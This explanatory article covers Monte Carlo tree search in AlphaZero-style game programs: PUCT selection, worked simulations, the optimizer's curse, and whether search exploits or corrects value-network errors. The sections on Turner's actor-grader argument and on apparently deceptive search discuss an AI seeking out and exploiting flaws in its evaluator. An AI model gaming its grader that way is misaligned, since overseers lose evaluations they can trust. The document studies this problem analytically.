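# Monte Carlo tree search over learned networks: error correction and error exploitation

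## How AlphaZero-style programs choose a move

Monte Carlo tree search is a method that computer programs use to choose a move in a game. The program looks ahead along many possible sequences of moves, scores the positions it reaches, and mostly explores the sequences that have scored well so far. The method dates from 2006 and soon became the basis of the strongest programs for Go, the East Asian board game in which two players compete to surround territory. From 2015 the company DeepMind combined it with neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose settings a computer adjusts by training on examples. The best-known result is the program AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it began with random play and no knowledge of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go beyond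 the rules. Within 24 hours of training it reached a superhuman level, and it defeated a world-champion program in each game.

### The game tree and the two networks

These games have two players, both of whom see the whole board, and what one player wins the other loses. The possible futures form a tree whose root is the current position. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, and further moves branch from there until the game ends. A program that could trace every branch to its end could find the best move with certainty. Go has far too many possible positions for that, about 10<sup>172</sup> according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), so a program has to stop partway down almost every branch and evaluate an unfinished game.

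AlphaZero does this with two learned functions. The value network takes a position and estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, on a scale from -1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). Lan, Zhang and colleagues note in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* that in a game without draws, a value v converts into a winning probability of (v + 1)/2. A value of +0.3 therefore means a 65% chance of winning.

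The policy network takes the same position and returns a probability for each move, which reflects how likely that move is to be good. This probability is called the move's prior because the program has it before any search begins. In Go, it returns 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. In AlphaZero, the two networks are two outputs of a single network, which learns from games the program plays against itself.

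Without searching, the program could play the move with the highest prior. Researchers call this version the raw network and use it as the baseline for measuring what search contributes. When the program does search, the priors narrow the tree. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for the conventional chess program Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 match games.

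### One simulation

The search builds a small part of the game tree in memory. Each simulation makes one pass from the current position down to a new position, which it adds to the tree, and back up. For every move in the stored tree, the program keeps the prior P, the visit count N (the number of simulations that passed through the move) and the search value Q (the average score those simulations returned). The program gets the first priors by running the network once on the current position.

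A simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, the program picks a move, goes to the position it leads to, picks a move there, and continues until it leaves the stored tree. At each position s it picks the move a with the highest total under a rule known as PUCT:

$$Q(s,a) + c \, P(s,a) \, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here Q(s,a), P(s,a) and N(s,a) are the search value, prior and visit count of move a in position s. The sum over all legal moves b is the number of simulations that have continued from s. The designers set the constant c, which controls the weight of the second term relative to the first. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, used c = 1.1 for the Go program KataGo. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, uses a value that starts at 1.25 and grows with the number of simulations, reaching about 1.29 after 800.

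The first term favours moves that have done well. The second gives a bonus to moves with a high prior or few visits. Suppose c is 1 and 100 simulations have continued from a position. A move with a prior of 0.1 that no simulation has tried gets a bonus of 0.1 × 10 = 1, as large as the difference between a draw and a certain win. A move with a prior of 0.6 and 80 visits gets a bonus of 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.07, so its total depends almost entirely on Q. The search therefore follows the priors at first and the averages later.

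An unvisited move has no average, so the designers must choose a value for it. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, sets Q to 0, the value of an even game. KataGo starts from the average score of the position where the move is played and subtracts up to 0.2, subtracting more when the moves already tried had high priors.

At the opponent's turns in the tree, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side, looking for moves that score well for the opponent. It has no separate model of the opponent and uses its own networks to predict the replies.

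Selection ends when the chosen move leads to a leaf, a position not yet in the stored tree. In the expansion step, the program adds the leaf to the tree and stores a prior and a visit count of zero for each legal move there.

The program then scores the leaf with the value network. If the game has ended there, it uses the true result under the rules instead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three uses of exact rules in AlphaZero's search: working out the position that follows a move, finding the legal moves, and recognising and scoring a finished game.

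Programs before AlphaGo scored a leaf by playing the game out to the end with fast, partly random moves, called a rollout, and recording who won. Rollouts gave Monte Carlo tree search its name, after the casino. AlphaZero doesn't use rollouts, but its search is still called Monte Carlo tree search.

In the last step, called the update or backup, the program carries the leaf's score back up the path it took. For each move on the path, it adds one to N and recalculates Q as the average of all the move's scores so far. It reverses the sign of the score at every level, since a position worth +0.3 to one player is worth -0.3 to the other. The next simulation starts from the root with the updated values of N and Q.

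### Four simulations by hand

In this example chess position, White has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The constant c is 1, unvisited moves have a Q of 0, and all scores are from White's point of view. The table shows each move's PUCT total at the start of each simulation, followed by the simulation's result.

| Simulation | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Move selected | Leaf score | After the update |
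|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | A | +0.30 | A: N = 1, Q = +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | -1.00 | A: N = 2, Q = -0.35 |
| 3 | -0.07 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.20 | B: N = 1, Q = +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.17 | B | +0.10 | B: N = 2, Q = +0.15 |

Before the first simulation no move has any visits, so the square root is zero and all three totals are equal. If the program breaks ties in favour of the highest prior, it selects A. The value network then scores the resulting position at +0.30 for White.

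In the second simulation, A still has the highest total, 0.30 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.60. The position after A is now in the tree, so the simulation goes one move further and selects Black's reply with the highest prior. That reply is checkmate, which scores -1 under the rules, so the average for A falls to (0.30 - 1)/2 = -0.35. The value network had rated the position after A as good for White even though Black could win at once, and its mistaken +0.30 is still one of the two scores in the average.

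By the third simulation, the total for A is -0.35 + 0.6 × 1.41/3, or about -0.07, and the total for B is 0.3 × 1.41, or about 0.42, so the search selects B. The value network scores the position after B at +0.20. The fourth simulation selects B again, continues through one reply by Black, and reaches a position that scores +0.10.

No simulation has selected C yet, and its total has risen each time only because its bonus has grown. If B's average stayed at +0.15, the ninth simulation would be the first to select C, since a low prior delays a move's selection but does not prevent it.

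### From visit counts to a move

When the simulations run out, the program, in its strongest setting, plays the root move with the most visits. In the example, A and B have two visits each after four simulations. A fifth simulation would select B, with a total of 0.35 against 0.20 for C and 0.05 for A, and the program would then play B.

The program plays each move with a probability proportional to N<sup>1/τ</sup>, where N is the move's visit count and τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a move with three visits out of five has a 60% chance of being played. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of playing the most-visited move approaches 100%. AlphaGo Zero used a temperature of 1 for the first 30 moves of its training games, to vary them, and a temperature near zero after that. Q affects the final choice only indirectly, through PUCT, which sends more simulations to moves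 with a high Q. The program doesn't choose by Q directly because a high average over a few simulations is weak evidence.

Real searches are much longer than the example. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations, taking about 0.4 seconds, for each move of its training games. MuZero ran 800 per move in board games. After a move, the program keeps the part of the tree that is still relevant and discards the rest.

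DeepMind's programs all work in roughly this way. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) treats AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero as four users of one search algorithm. KataGo, which Wu developed independently, follows the same design. The five programs differ mainly in what surrounds the search:

- AlphaGo (2015–2016) learned first from human games, had separate policy and value networks, and combined the value network's score with rollouts.
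- AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned only from games against itself, merged the two networks and dropped rollouts; it beat the earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, as DeepMind (2017) announced.
- AlphaZero (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, allowed for draws, and trained one network continually instead of testing each new version against the best so far.
- MuZero (2019) replaced the exact rules inside the search tree with a model that it learned from experience.
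- KataGo (2019), an open-source Go program, added further training targets, such as the final owner of each point, and surpassed an earlier open replication of AlphaZero with about a fiftieth of the computation.

### How much search adds

Researchers measure playing strength in Elo ratings. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win, and a player with a 200-point lead should win about three games in four.

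*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, has the clearest measurement of how much search adds. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues held a tournament between versions of AlphaGo at five seconds a move and entered AlphaGo Zero's raw network as a separate player. The network was rated 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search.

Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000. Nobody could check that figure by direct play, but the other entrants' ratings help show how large the gap is. AlphaGo Fan, which defeated the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated 3,144, slightly above the raw network. AlphaGo Lee, which defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, was rated 3,739, more than 1,400 points below AlphaGo Zero with search. Lan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Policy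 Value Monte Carlo Tree Search*, took the result as a hint that better training of the policy network could not easily replace search.

KataGo shows a similar pattern, and its raw network is already strong by human standards. Wang and colleagues estimated its level in two ways. On KGS, an online Go server, three accounts that played the moves of a slightly older raw network ranked between 31st and 35th. The human players near them ranked between 6th and 78th in Europe, which suggests that the network plays like a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo with other programs, starting from one that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. This comparison gave the raw network a rating of about 2,738 on a scale for human professionals, the level of a weak professional.

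A search of eight simulations per move raised KataGo's rating by about 325 points, enough to place it among the world's top 500 players. Beyond 128 simulations, it was superhuman. At 512, the total gain was about 1,762 points and its rating was 4,500, when the highest-rated human had 3,845. Between 8 and 512 simulations, each doubling added about 240 points, so KataGo would win roughly four games in five against a version with half as many simulations.

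These KataGo figures are less certain than they look. The gains were measured in games between KataGo networks, and Silver and colleagues warned that such ratings come out unrealistically high unless matches against humans anchor them. The estimates also assume that if one program beats a second, and the second beats a third, the first will beat the third by a predictable margin. Neither problem is large enough to cast doubt on the direction of the effect.

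The gain of about 2,000 Elo points from search is nevertheless puzzling, because the network and its errors stay the same. PUCT directs simulations towards moves with a high Q, which is an average of scores that come mostly from the value network. When Silver and colleagues compared the value network's predictions with the results of professional games, the mean squared error was 0.180, on a scale where calling every position even would give 0.25. Part of that error comes from mistakes the players made later in the game, but part is the network's own. A search through thousands of positions will reach some that the network scores too highly, and PUCT will then send more simulations towards them. From this alone, one would expect a longer search to find more of the network's errors and play worse.

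## What it means for a search to exploit or correct errors

A wrong score for a position may lead the program towards a bad move. Later simulations may instead search beyond the position, find better evidence of its value, and lead the program to drop a move it would otherwise have played. Both happen, so explaining why search helps requires finding out which happens more often and under what conditions.

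### Two definitions and how to measure them

A search exploits an error when it chooses a worse move because the evaluator overrates the positions that the move leads to. The evaluator is whatever scores the leaf positions, which in AlphaZero is mostly the value network. A search corrects an error when it chooses a better move than the raw network would, because looking ahead exposed a wrong evaluation.

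In the earlier four-simulation example, the search corrected an error. The policy network preferred move A and the value network scored it at +0.30, but the second simulation ran into checkmate and the program played B. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes this as ordinary behaviour, in which a search can discover a dangerous reply, lower its estimate and give more visits to a safer move. The search could instead have exploited the error if the policy network had preferred B and the checkmate had been deeper than any simulation went. The inflated score for A could then have led the search to choose a losing move over a sound one.

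To measure either effect, a researcher needs the true values of the moves, which are known exactly in a solved game and can otherwise be estimated with a much stronger program. To test for correction, the researcher checks that the search chose a better move than the raw network did, and that it did so because it revised a wrong score. To test for exploitation, the researcher reruns the search with accurate scores in place of the inflated ones beneath the chosen move. If the program now plays a better move, the inflated scores caused the mistake, and the difference in true value between the two moves is the size of the mistake.

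A search can correct one error and exploit another in the same decision. Suppose the raw network's move loses, the search's move draws, and the search passed over a winning move because it overrated the drawing one. Elo ratings measure only the net effect, so the gain of about 2,000 points from search shows that correction far outweighs exploitation in ordinary games, but not how much exploitation remains.

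Exploitation is also easy to confuse with inflated estimates and with deliberate attempts to fool the evaluator. An estimate is inflated if, for example, the program rates its chosen move at +0.6 when the move is worth +0.4, but this does no harm if every other move is worth less than +0.4. A person or program may also deliberately look for inputs that fool the evaluator, but a search can choose a worse move without being designed to find such inputs.

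### The optimizer's curse

The standard account of inflated estimates comes from decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of options such as research projects or oil fields and recommend the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the recommended option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. This holds even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each is right on average, because picking the highest estimate favours options whose value was overestimated.

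In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With four options the average is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof of the general result. Let V be an option's estimate and μ its true value. Let i* be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

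$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_j \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j$$

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than j, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than i*. The right side is the error in the estimate of one fixed option, which averages zero, so the left side, the error in the estimate of the chosen option, averages zero or more.

The proof concerns the estimate, not how good the choice is. A second example separates the two, using three options with true values of -Δ, 0 and +Δ and the same errors as before. The table gives the results from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced the original overestimates because a simulation error had made them too small.

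| Gap between options (Δ) | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The overestimate is largest when the gap is zero, but the choice can't do any harm there because all three options are equally good. At a gap of 1, the overestimate is smaller, but 27% of the choices are wrong. The size of the overestimate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does, though it's still worth measuring. *Searching Beyond the Data* (Segan, Pysher and colleagues, 2026) measured it for a program that picks teams in a video game, and found that the model overestimated its top-rated teams by about 1.4 percentage points.

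### When the highest score is still the best bet

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate back towards what one would have expected before seeing it. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the adjusted estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V - m)$$

Here m is the average true value of options of this kind, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. An estimate moves further towards m the noisier it is, and does not move if it is exact.

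If σ is the same for every option, every estimate shrinks towards m by the same fraction and their order doesn't change. The top-scored option still has the highest expected value, although its score is too high. Choosing it will sometimes be a mistake, as in the table, but no other rule that uses only the scores would do better on average.

A better selection rule can reduce exploitation only if errors differ between the options. For example, some scores may be noisier than others. Adjusting for reliability can then change the order, because a high but unreliable score can fall below a lower, more reliable one. A comment on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu for the result that, if reliability varies enough, taking the highest estimate can predictably select the wrong option.

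A systematic error can also make a search choose the worse move. Suppose a value network overrates by 0.6 every Go position that contains one kind of surrounded group. A move worth 0 that leads to such positions will look better than a move worth 0.5 that avoids them, and scoring more positions of the same kind won't help. This is a shared error, a mistake that the network makes in the same direction on many related positions. An error that raises every move's score by 0.3 is harmless, since the order of the moves stays the same.

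### One good move against fifty bad ones

A simple example shows how badly unequal noise can affect the choice of move. A program has 51 moves to choose from and plays the one its evaluator scores highest. One move has a true value of 0.5, and the evaluator scores it exactly. The other fifty have a true value of 0, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.25.

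A bad move is rated above the good one only if its error exceeds two standard deviations, which has a probability of 2.3%. The chance that all fifty bad moves are rated below 0.5 is 0.977<sup>50</sup>, or about 32%. So a bad move gets the highest rating about 68% of the time, even though the evaluator is unbiased and rates the good move correctly. The program's average result is 0.16, compared with 0.5 if it always chose the good move.

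With one bad move the program goes wrong 2% of the time, with ten 21%, and with two hundred 99%. Results like these make search look dangerous, because the more options a program examines, the more likely it is that a bad one will get a high score by luck.

If the good move's score had the same noise as the others, the good move would rank first about 41% of the time, more often than when its score was exact, because noise could now raise its score too. A bad move would still rank first most of the time, but each particular bad move would do so only about 1.2% of the time, and the top-scored move would be the best choice available.

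When only the bad moves have noisy scores, the program can do much better by adjusting those scores. If it assumes that the true values of bad moves vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the same as the noise, it halves their scores and leaves the good move's exact score unchanged. A bad move is then chosen only if its original score is above 1.0, which happens in about one list in 600.

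Scores in a game tree are usually unequally noisy, because finished games have exact scores and unfinished ones have only estimates. AlphaZero's search does not apply Smith and Winkler's adjustment to its leaf scores, so it needs some other way to avoid the failure in the example.

### Turner's argument about graders

The fifty-move program does not try to fool its evaluator. Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), argued in 2022, partly with Garrett Baker, that some proposed AI systems would try to fool theirs.

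The proposals have two parts, an actor that suggests plans and a grader that evaluates them. To get a system that makes diamonds, for example, designers build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will yield, and they train the actor to look for plans with the highest possible grades. Turner objects that such an actor would pursue diamonds only as a means to high grades. Any realistic grader will give absurdly high grades to some plans that produce no diamonds. There will be many of these, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and a sufficiently capable actor will find them and prefer them to plans that do produce diamonds.

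He illustrates this with two children, one who wants to work hard and one who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. The second child learns that she judges him more favourably when he spends time near a gym teacher she likes. At first the two children behave alike. As they become cleverer, the second gets better at finding flaws in his mother's judgement and has an incentive to exploit them, which the first child lacks.

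Turner regarded this as the optimizer's curse at its most severe, and he doubted that Smith and Winkler's remedy would be enough. The adjustment relies on assumptions about typical values and the size of the errors, and a wide enough search would find the places where those assumptions are wrong. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence. But he expected the problem to be mild when the set of possible actions is small. He also didn't consider it optimizing for a grader when someone thinks of five ways to spend a day and picks the one that sounds most fun.

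The most substantial of the commenters' several objections was that the alternative has a similar weakness. Designers who try to directly give a system the goal of making diamonds might accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, and it would then pursue the wrong goal just as effectively. On this view, a grader only has to be robust enough that the actor can't find its errors, and it could inspect the actor's reasoning as well as the finished plan. Turner's side replied that both designs risk instilling the wrong goal, but that only the grader design adds an actor with a reason to look for the grader's mistakes.

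Another objection was that planning is too useful to give up, so researchers will have to learn how to do it safely. One commenter doubted that limiting the search to a few plausible plans removes the problem, since people who consider only a few ideas still fall for scams and cults. Others thought the source of the plans matters a lot. Asking a language model to write an essay praising a company usually gives a sensible essay, but searching all possible texts for the one the model rates as most probable may give the word "good" repeated hundreds of times.

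AlphaZero's search partly fits Turner's description. PUCT sends simulations towards moves with high average scores from a learned evaluator, and the number of positions it could reach is enormous. But the search has no information about how the value network works or where it is weak, so it cannot deliberately target the network's errors. It can favour moves that lead to inflated scores only after its simulations have reached the positions with those scores.

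A search that exploits its value network's errors can look deceptive from outside. *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* considers a position that is lost but that the value network doesn't rate as a certain loss. Moves that keep the network from detecting the loss will score higher than moves that improve the real chances but make the weakness more obvious. The program would then choose moves that preserve its overestimate of its chances, without having that as a goal.

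By contrast, *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a chess search that deliberately looks for misjudged positions so that training can correct them. In one of its training games, the best move would have kept the position level, but the modified search played a pawn move because a shallow search rated the resulting position slightly in White's favour. One move later, the network's evaluation had fallen to about -0.34, close to the true value. Ordinary PUCT search avoided the position, which is some evidence that it does not seek out such errors by default.

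### Direct and amortised optimization

Beren Millidge, another alignment researcher, distinguishes two ways of finding a good answer, which helps locate the risk within such a program. In direct optimization, a system works out each answer afresh by comparing possible answers, and Monte Carlo tree search is one of his main examples. In amortised optimization, a system uses many solved problems to learn a function that goes straight from a problem to an answer. Training takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little, so the computation spent on training is spread out, or amortised, over all the later uses.

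One commenter illustrated the difference between direct and amortised optimization with a language model whose answers are rated by a learned scoring function. Generating a hundred answers and keeping the highest-scoring one is direct optimization. Training the model until its first answer tends to score highly is amortised optimization against the same function.

Millidge expects direct and amortised optimisers to fail differently. With enough computing power, a direct optimiser can behave in ways it never has before. An amortised optimiser depends on how well its learned function generalises, so its behaviour should stay closer to the examples it learned from. Some commenters doubted that this makes amortised systems safer, since a large enough set of examples could include unwanted answers.

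AlphaZero combines an amortised network with direct optimization, in the form of the search that the network guides. This helps explain why exploitation and correction are hard to separate. The search can reach unusual positions that the network misjudges, and for the same reason it can find a winning reply that the network has missed. Reducing the search to avoid exploitation would also give up correction.

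### The case for correction

The worry that search magnifies errors predates AlphaZero. Conventional chess programs use minimax, which assumes each player will always pick the move with the best score for them. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that repeatedly taking the maximum of noisy scores tends to increase the noise, so a deeper search can give a less reliable result. Nau, Pearl and others have studied this effect, called search pathology, but it is uncommon in practice.

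The program in the fifty-move example scores each move once and plays the winner. It never looks at what happens after a move with a suspiciously high score, and it never learns from a bad choice. AlphaZero's search does look further, and its training uses the results. One commenter on a related discussion made a similar point about game-playing systems: the network's estimates derive from actual wins and losses, so over time the whole system corrects them. Whether these differences are enough depends on five premises:

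1. The rules and the final results that the search uses are exact.
2. Errors in the scores of the positions under a move largely cancel.
3. The choice of move does not jump to one high score.
4. Training repairs the errors that search seeks out.
5. The positions met in play resemble those in training.

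## Why true game rules expose wrong evaluations

The first premise is that the search uses exact rules and exact final results. This is true by design in chess, shogi and Go, because programmers can write out the complete rules and AlphaZero's search follows them at every step. Grounding here means using exact rules rather than learned ones. When the value network misjudges a position, grounding lets the search look at what would really happen next. It doesn't make the network more accurate, and the network still scores nearly every leaf.

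### What the rules supply

AlphaZero's policy network returns a probability for every move in a fixed list, including moves that are illegal in the current position. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the program uses the rules to remove illegal moves everywhere in the search tree. Without this step, a simulation could move a bishop through a pawn, reach a position that can never arise, and pass its score back to the root, where it would influence the choice of move.

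AlphaZero's search also uses the rules to compute the exact position after each move, so errors in the position don't build up with depth. A learned model that predicted each new position correctly 99% of the time would get a line of 50 moves entirely right only 61% of the time. MuZero has a version of this risk because it searches with a learned model.

The true result at the end of a game contains no error for the search to exploit, but that result depends on the rules the designers chose. Silver and colleagues scored long Go games under Tromp-Taylor rules, which are precise enough for a program to apply without judgement, and counted chess and shogi games as draws if they exceeded a maximum length.

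Most simulations stop long before the end of a game. A game of Go often lasts more than 200 moves, and a search of 1,600 simulations in the opening normally reaches no finished game. Every score in the tree then comes from the value network, and the rules can help only by determining which positions the network scores.

### A capture and its refutation

Suppose White can take a knight with a rook. The value network scores the position after the capture at +0.6 for White, who is now a knight ahead, but the score doesn't account for Black's reply, which takes the rook. White's alternative is a quiet move that consistently scores +0.1.

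Black's recapture is legal, so it is in the tree, and the second simulation to try the capture goes on to the recapture. With the rook gone, the network scores the new position at -0.5. If the next eight simulations through the capture also follow the recapture and return -0.5, the average becomes

$$Q = \frac{0.6 + 9 \times (-0.5)}{10} = -0.39$$

which is well below the quiet move's +0.1. The mistaken first score is still in the average, but it now makes up only a tenth of it.

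These ten simulations are interleaved with simulations of the quiet move. If c is 1 and the priors are 0.8 for the capture and 0.2 for the quiet move, PUCT sends the first three simulations to the capture and the fourth to the quiet move. The capture gets its tenth visit on the 43rd simulation, when the quiet move already has 33. The search has corrected the network's error, since the raw network would have played the capture.

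The same value network produced both the +0.6 and the -0.5 that corrected it. The correction worked because the second position was easier to evaluate. The rook was already off the board, whereas in the first position the network had to predict its loss. If the network had also scored the position after the recapture at +0.6, the search would not have lowered its estimate of the capture. So exact rules expose a wrong evaluation only when the search reaches positions that the network evaluates more accurately or where the game ends.

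### The simulated opponent

The search found the recapture because it picks Black's moves by their value to Black. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes this as maximising and minimising the score at alternate levels of the tree. If the network overrates a position for White with Black to move, the search will prefer whichever replies lower White's score.

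A high starting value for unvisited moves can help the search find a refutation sooner. Suppose Black has two replies to an overrated move. One has a prior of 0.95 and scores -0.6 for Black, in line with the network's mistaken evaluation. The other is a refutation with a prior of 0.05. AlphaGo Zero starts unvisited moves at 0, which is higher than -0.6. With the exploration constant c at 1, the search therefore tries the refutation on the second simulation that continues from this position. With KataGo's lower starting value, the search would need more than 40 simulations to try the refutation.

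The simulated opponent can also exploit errors. Suppose White can sacrifice a rook for an attack that is really worth +0.4, but after one of Black's replies the network overweights the missing rook and scores White's position at -0.3. This error steers the search towards that reply, which pulls the sacrifice's average below the quiet move's +0.1. The program then plays the quiet move, even though the sacrifice is better.

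More search can correct this mistake too. After Black's reply it is White's turn, and the search prefers moves that raise White's score. If it finds the attack, better scores outweigh the -0.3 and the sacrifice's score rises again. At each player's turn, the search therefore tests the positions that the network overrates for the other player. The errors most likely to remain are those at the edge of the tree, where the search has not yet explored any replies, and those that the network repeats in every position that follows.

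The search can miss even a short refutation because it uses the same policy network to choose moves for both sides. If the network gives the refuting reply a very low prior, the search may overlook a move that a real opponent would play. Monte Carlo tree search had trouble with short refutations even before it used neural networks. Nguyen and Ramanujan recount earlier work on "shallow traps", positions in games such as chess where the opponent can force a win within a few moves. That work found that UCT, an older form of the search whose bonus depends only on visit counts, tended to misjudge these positions.

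### The convergence argument

A stronger claim for grounding is that enough search will remove all of the network's errors. It came up in the comments under Turner's 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, in a dispute about whether AI systems trained with a reward end up pursuing that reward. In chess and Go, the reward is the result of the game.

One commenter argued that AlphaZero plainly does pursue winning. If the search runs long enough, the tree grows into the complete game, true results replace the network's guesses, and the errors in those guesses disappear. On this view, the network is only a store of past search results that saves time. As evidence, the commenter noted that Go programs of this kind gave up stones and territory to make the win safer when ahead, and took large risks when behind. That is how a program should play if only winning counts, and not the margin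 of victory or the number of pieces captured.

A low prior only delays a move, so the search eventually returns to every legal move whose prior is above zero and, in a game of finite length, reaches every position. The network scores each unfinished position only once, when the search adds it to the tree. The number of network scores is therefore limited, while simulations can return to finished games without limit, so true results come to dominate the averages.

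The search must also spend a shrinking share of its visits on bad moves, or their results would keep distorting the averages. Suppose a move with prior P is worth Δ less than the best move. PUCT keeps selecting it only while its bonus makes up the difference, so after n simulations it has about cP√n/Δ visits. If c is 1, P is 0.1 and Δ is 0.2, the move gets about 50 visits out of 10,000 (0.5%) and 500 out of a million (0.05%). Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT, which uses a different bonus, identifies the best move in the limit.

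Turner disagreed with the commenter. He accepted that a system would be optimizing the reward if most of its optimization came from searching directly on true results, but he denied that AlphaZero works this way. Its search relies on a learned evaluator, and training an evaluator on wins and losses doesn't guarantee that the whole system pursues winning. It might pursue something that correlated with winning during training, such as capturing pieces, or something stranger. He also argued that AlphaZero was still extremely good without its tree search, which suggested to him that much of its skill lay in the network.

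The commenter is right about unlimited search in these games, since the network's scores would eventually stop affecting the choice of move. Turner's description fits real searches better. When the network supplies nearly all the scores, the search favours moves the network scores highly, which are good only as far as the network is accurate. Turner's point about playing without search is less convincing, since AlphaGo Zero played far worse without it and its raw network had learned from earlier searches. Another participant in the thread noted that a program given enough extra search can reliably beat a copy of itself, although both use the same fixed network.

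### How long convergence can take

The convergence argument doesn't establish how many simulations convergence takes, and in some trees the number is extremely large. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a tree in which UCT eventually finds the best option but may first spend a very long time on worse ones. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof and extends the result to AlphaZero's selection rule.

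The tree is a chain of D decisions for a single player, who can stop or continue at each one. Stopping at the first decision gives a reward of 1 - 1/D, stopping at the second gives 1 - 2/D, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing every time gives the best reward, 1. With 20 decisions, the rewards for stopping are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and so on. The best path resembles a chess combination that gives up more material with every move and ends in checkmate.

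Every reward in this tree is exact, and no value network is involved. The search still goes wrong because, until it has found the reward of 1, continuing always looks worse than stopping. At each decision the average for continuing is at least 1/D lower, so the search continues only when the bonus covers that gap. Let m<sub>d</sub> be the number of simulations that have continued at least d times, and let k be the PUCT constant multiplied by the prior, which Orseau and Munos set at 1/2 for both options. For the search to reach the end of the chain, every decision on the way must satisfy

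$$k\,\frac{\sqrt{m_{d-1}}}{m_d + 1} \ge \frac{1}{D}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad m_{d-1} \ge \left(\frac{m_d}{kD}\right)^2$$

With k at 2 and D at 20, kD is 40. If one decision needs 16,000 visits, the decision before it needs at least (16,000/40)<sup>2</sup>, or 160,000. The one before that needs 16 million, and the next two need 160 billion and 1.6 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Repeated squaring makes the total T, the number of simulations before the search first finds the best reward, grow as an exponential of an exponential. For AlphaZero's rule, the lower bound is

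$$T \ge 2^{\,2^{\lfloor D - 1 - 2\log_2(kD) \rfloor}}$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Orseau and Munos derive a separate bound for polynomial UCT, a variant that Coquelin and Munos proposed to make the search explore more. Its bonus is the square root of √m<sub>d-1</sub>/m<sub>d</sub>, and its lower bound is

$$T \ge 2^{\,2^{\lfloor D - 2 - 4\log_2 D \rfloor}}$$

The table compares both bounds with the roughly 2<sup>D</sup> steps needed to search a complete binary tree of the same depth. For AlphaZero's rule, k is 2.

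| Depth D | Complete search | Polynomial UCT, at least | AlphaZero's rule, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 2 | 2<sup>256</sup> (about 10<sup>77</sup>) |
| 25 | about 34 million | 65,536 | 2<sup>4,096</sup> |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 2<sup>256</sup> | 2<sup>131,072</sup> |

These figures come from the paper's formulas, which give smaller values than its own examples of 2<sup>1,024</sup> for polynomial UCT at depth 25 and 2<sup>2,048</sup> for AlphaZero's rule at depth 20. Both columns are lower bounds, so they don't show which rule is slower in practice. Ordinary UCT has a worse bound than either, a tower of repeated exponentials whose height grows with D.

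Coquelin and Munos attribute this failure to excessive optimism. The search stops exploring branches that look bad at first too soon, because its bonuses are too small to allow for how much an average may still change. Coquelin and Munos also proposed much larger bonuses near the root, which prevent the failure but make the search try both options almost equally for a time that grows exponentially with depth. This makes the search much slower even on easy trees, such as one where one branch contains only zeros and the other only ones.

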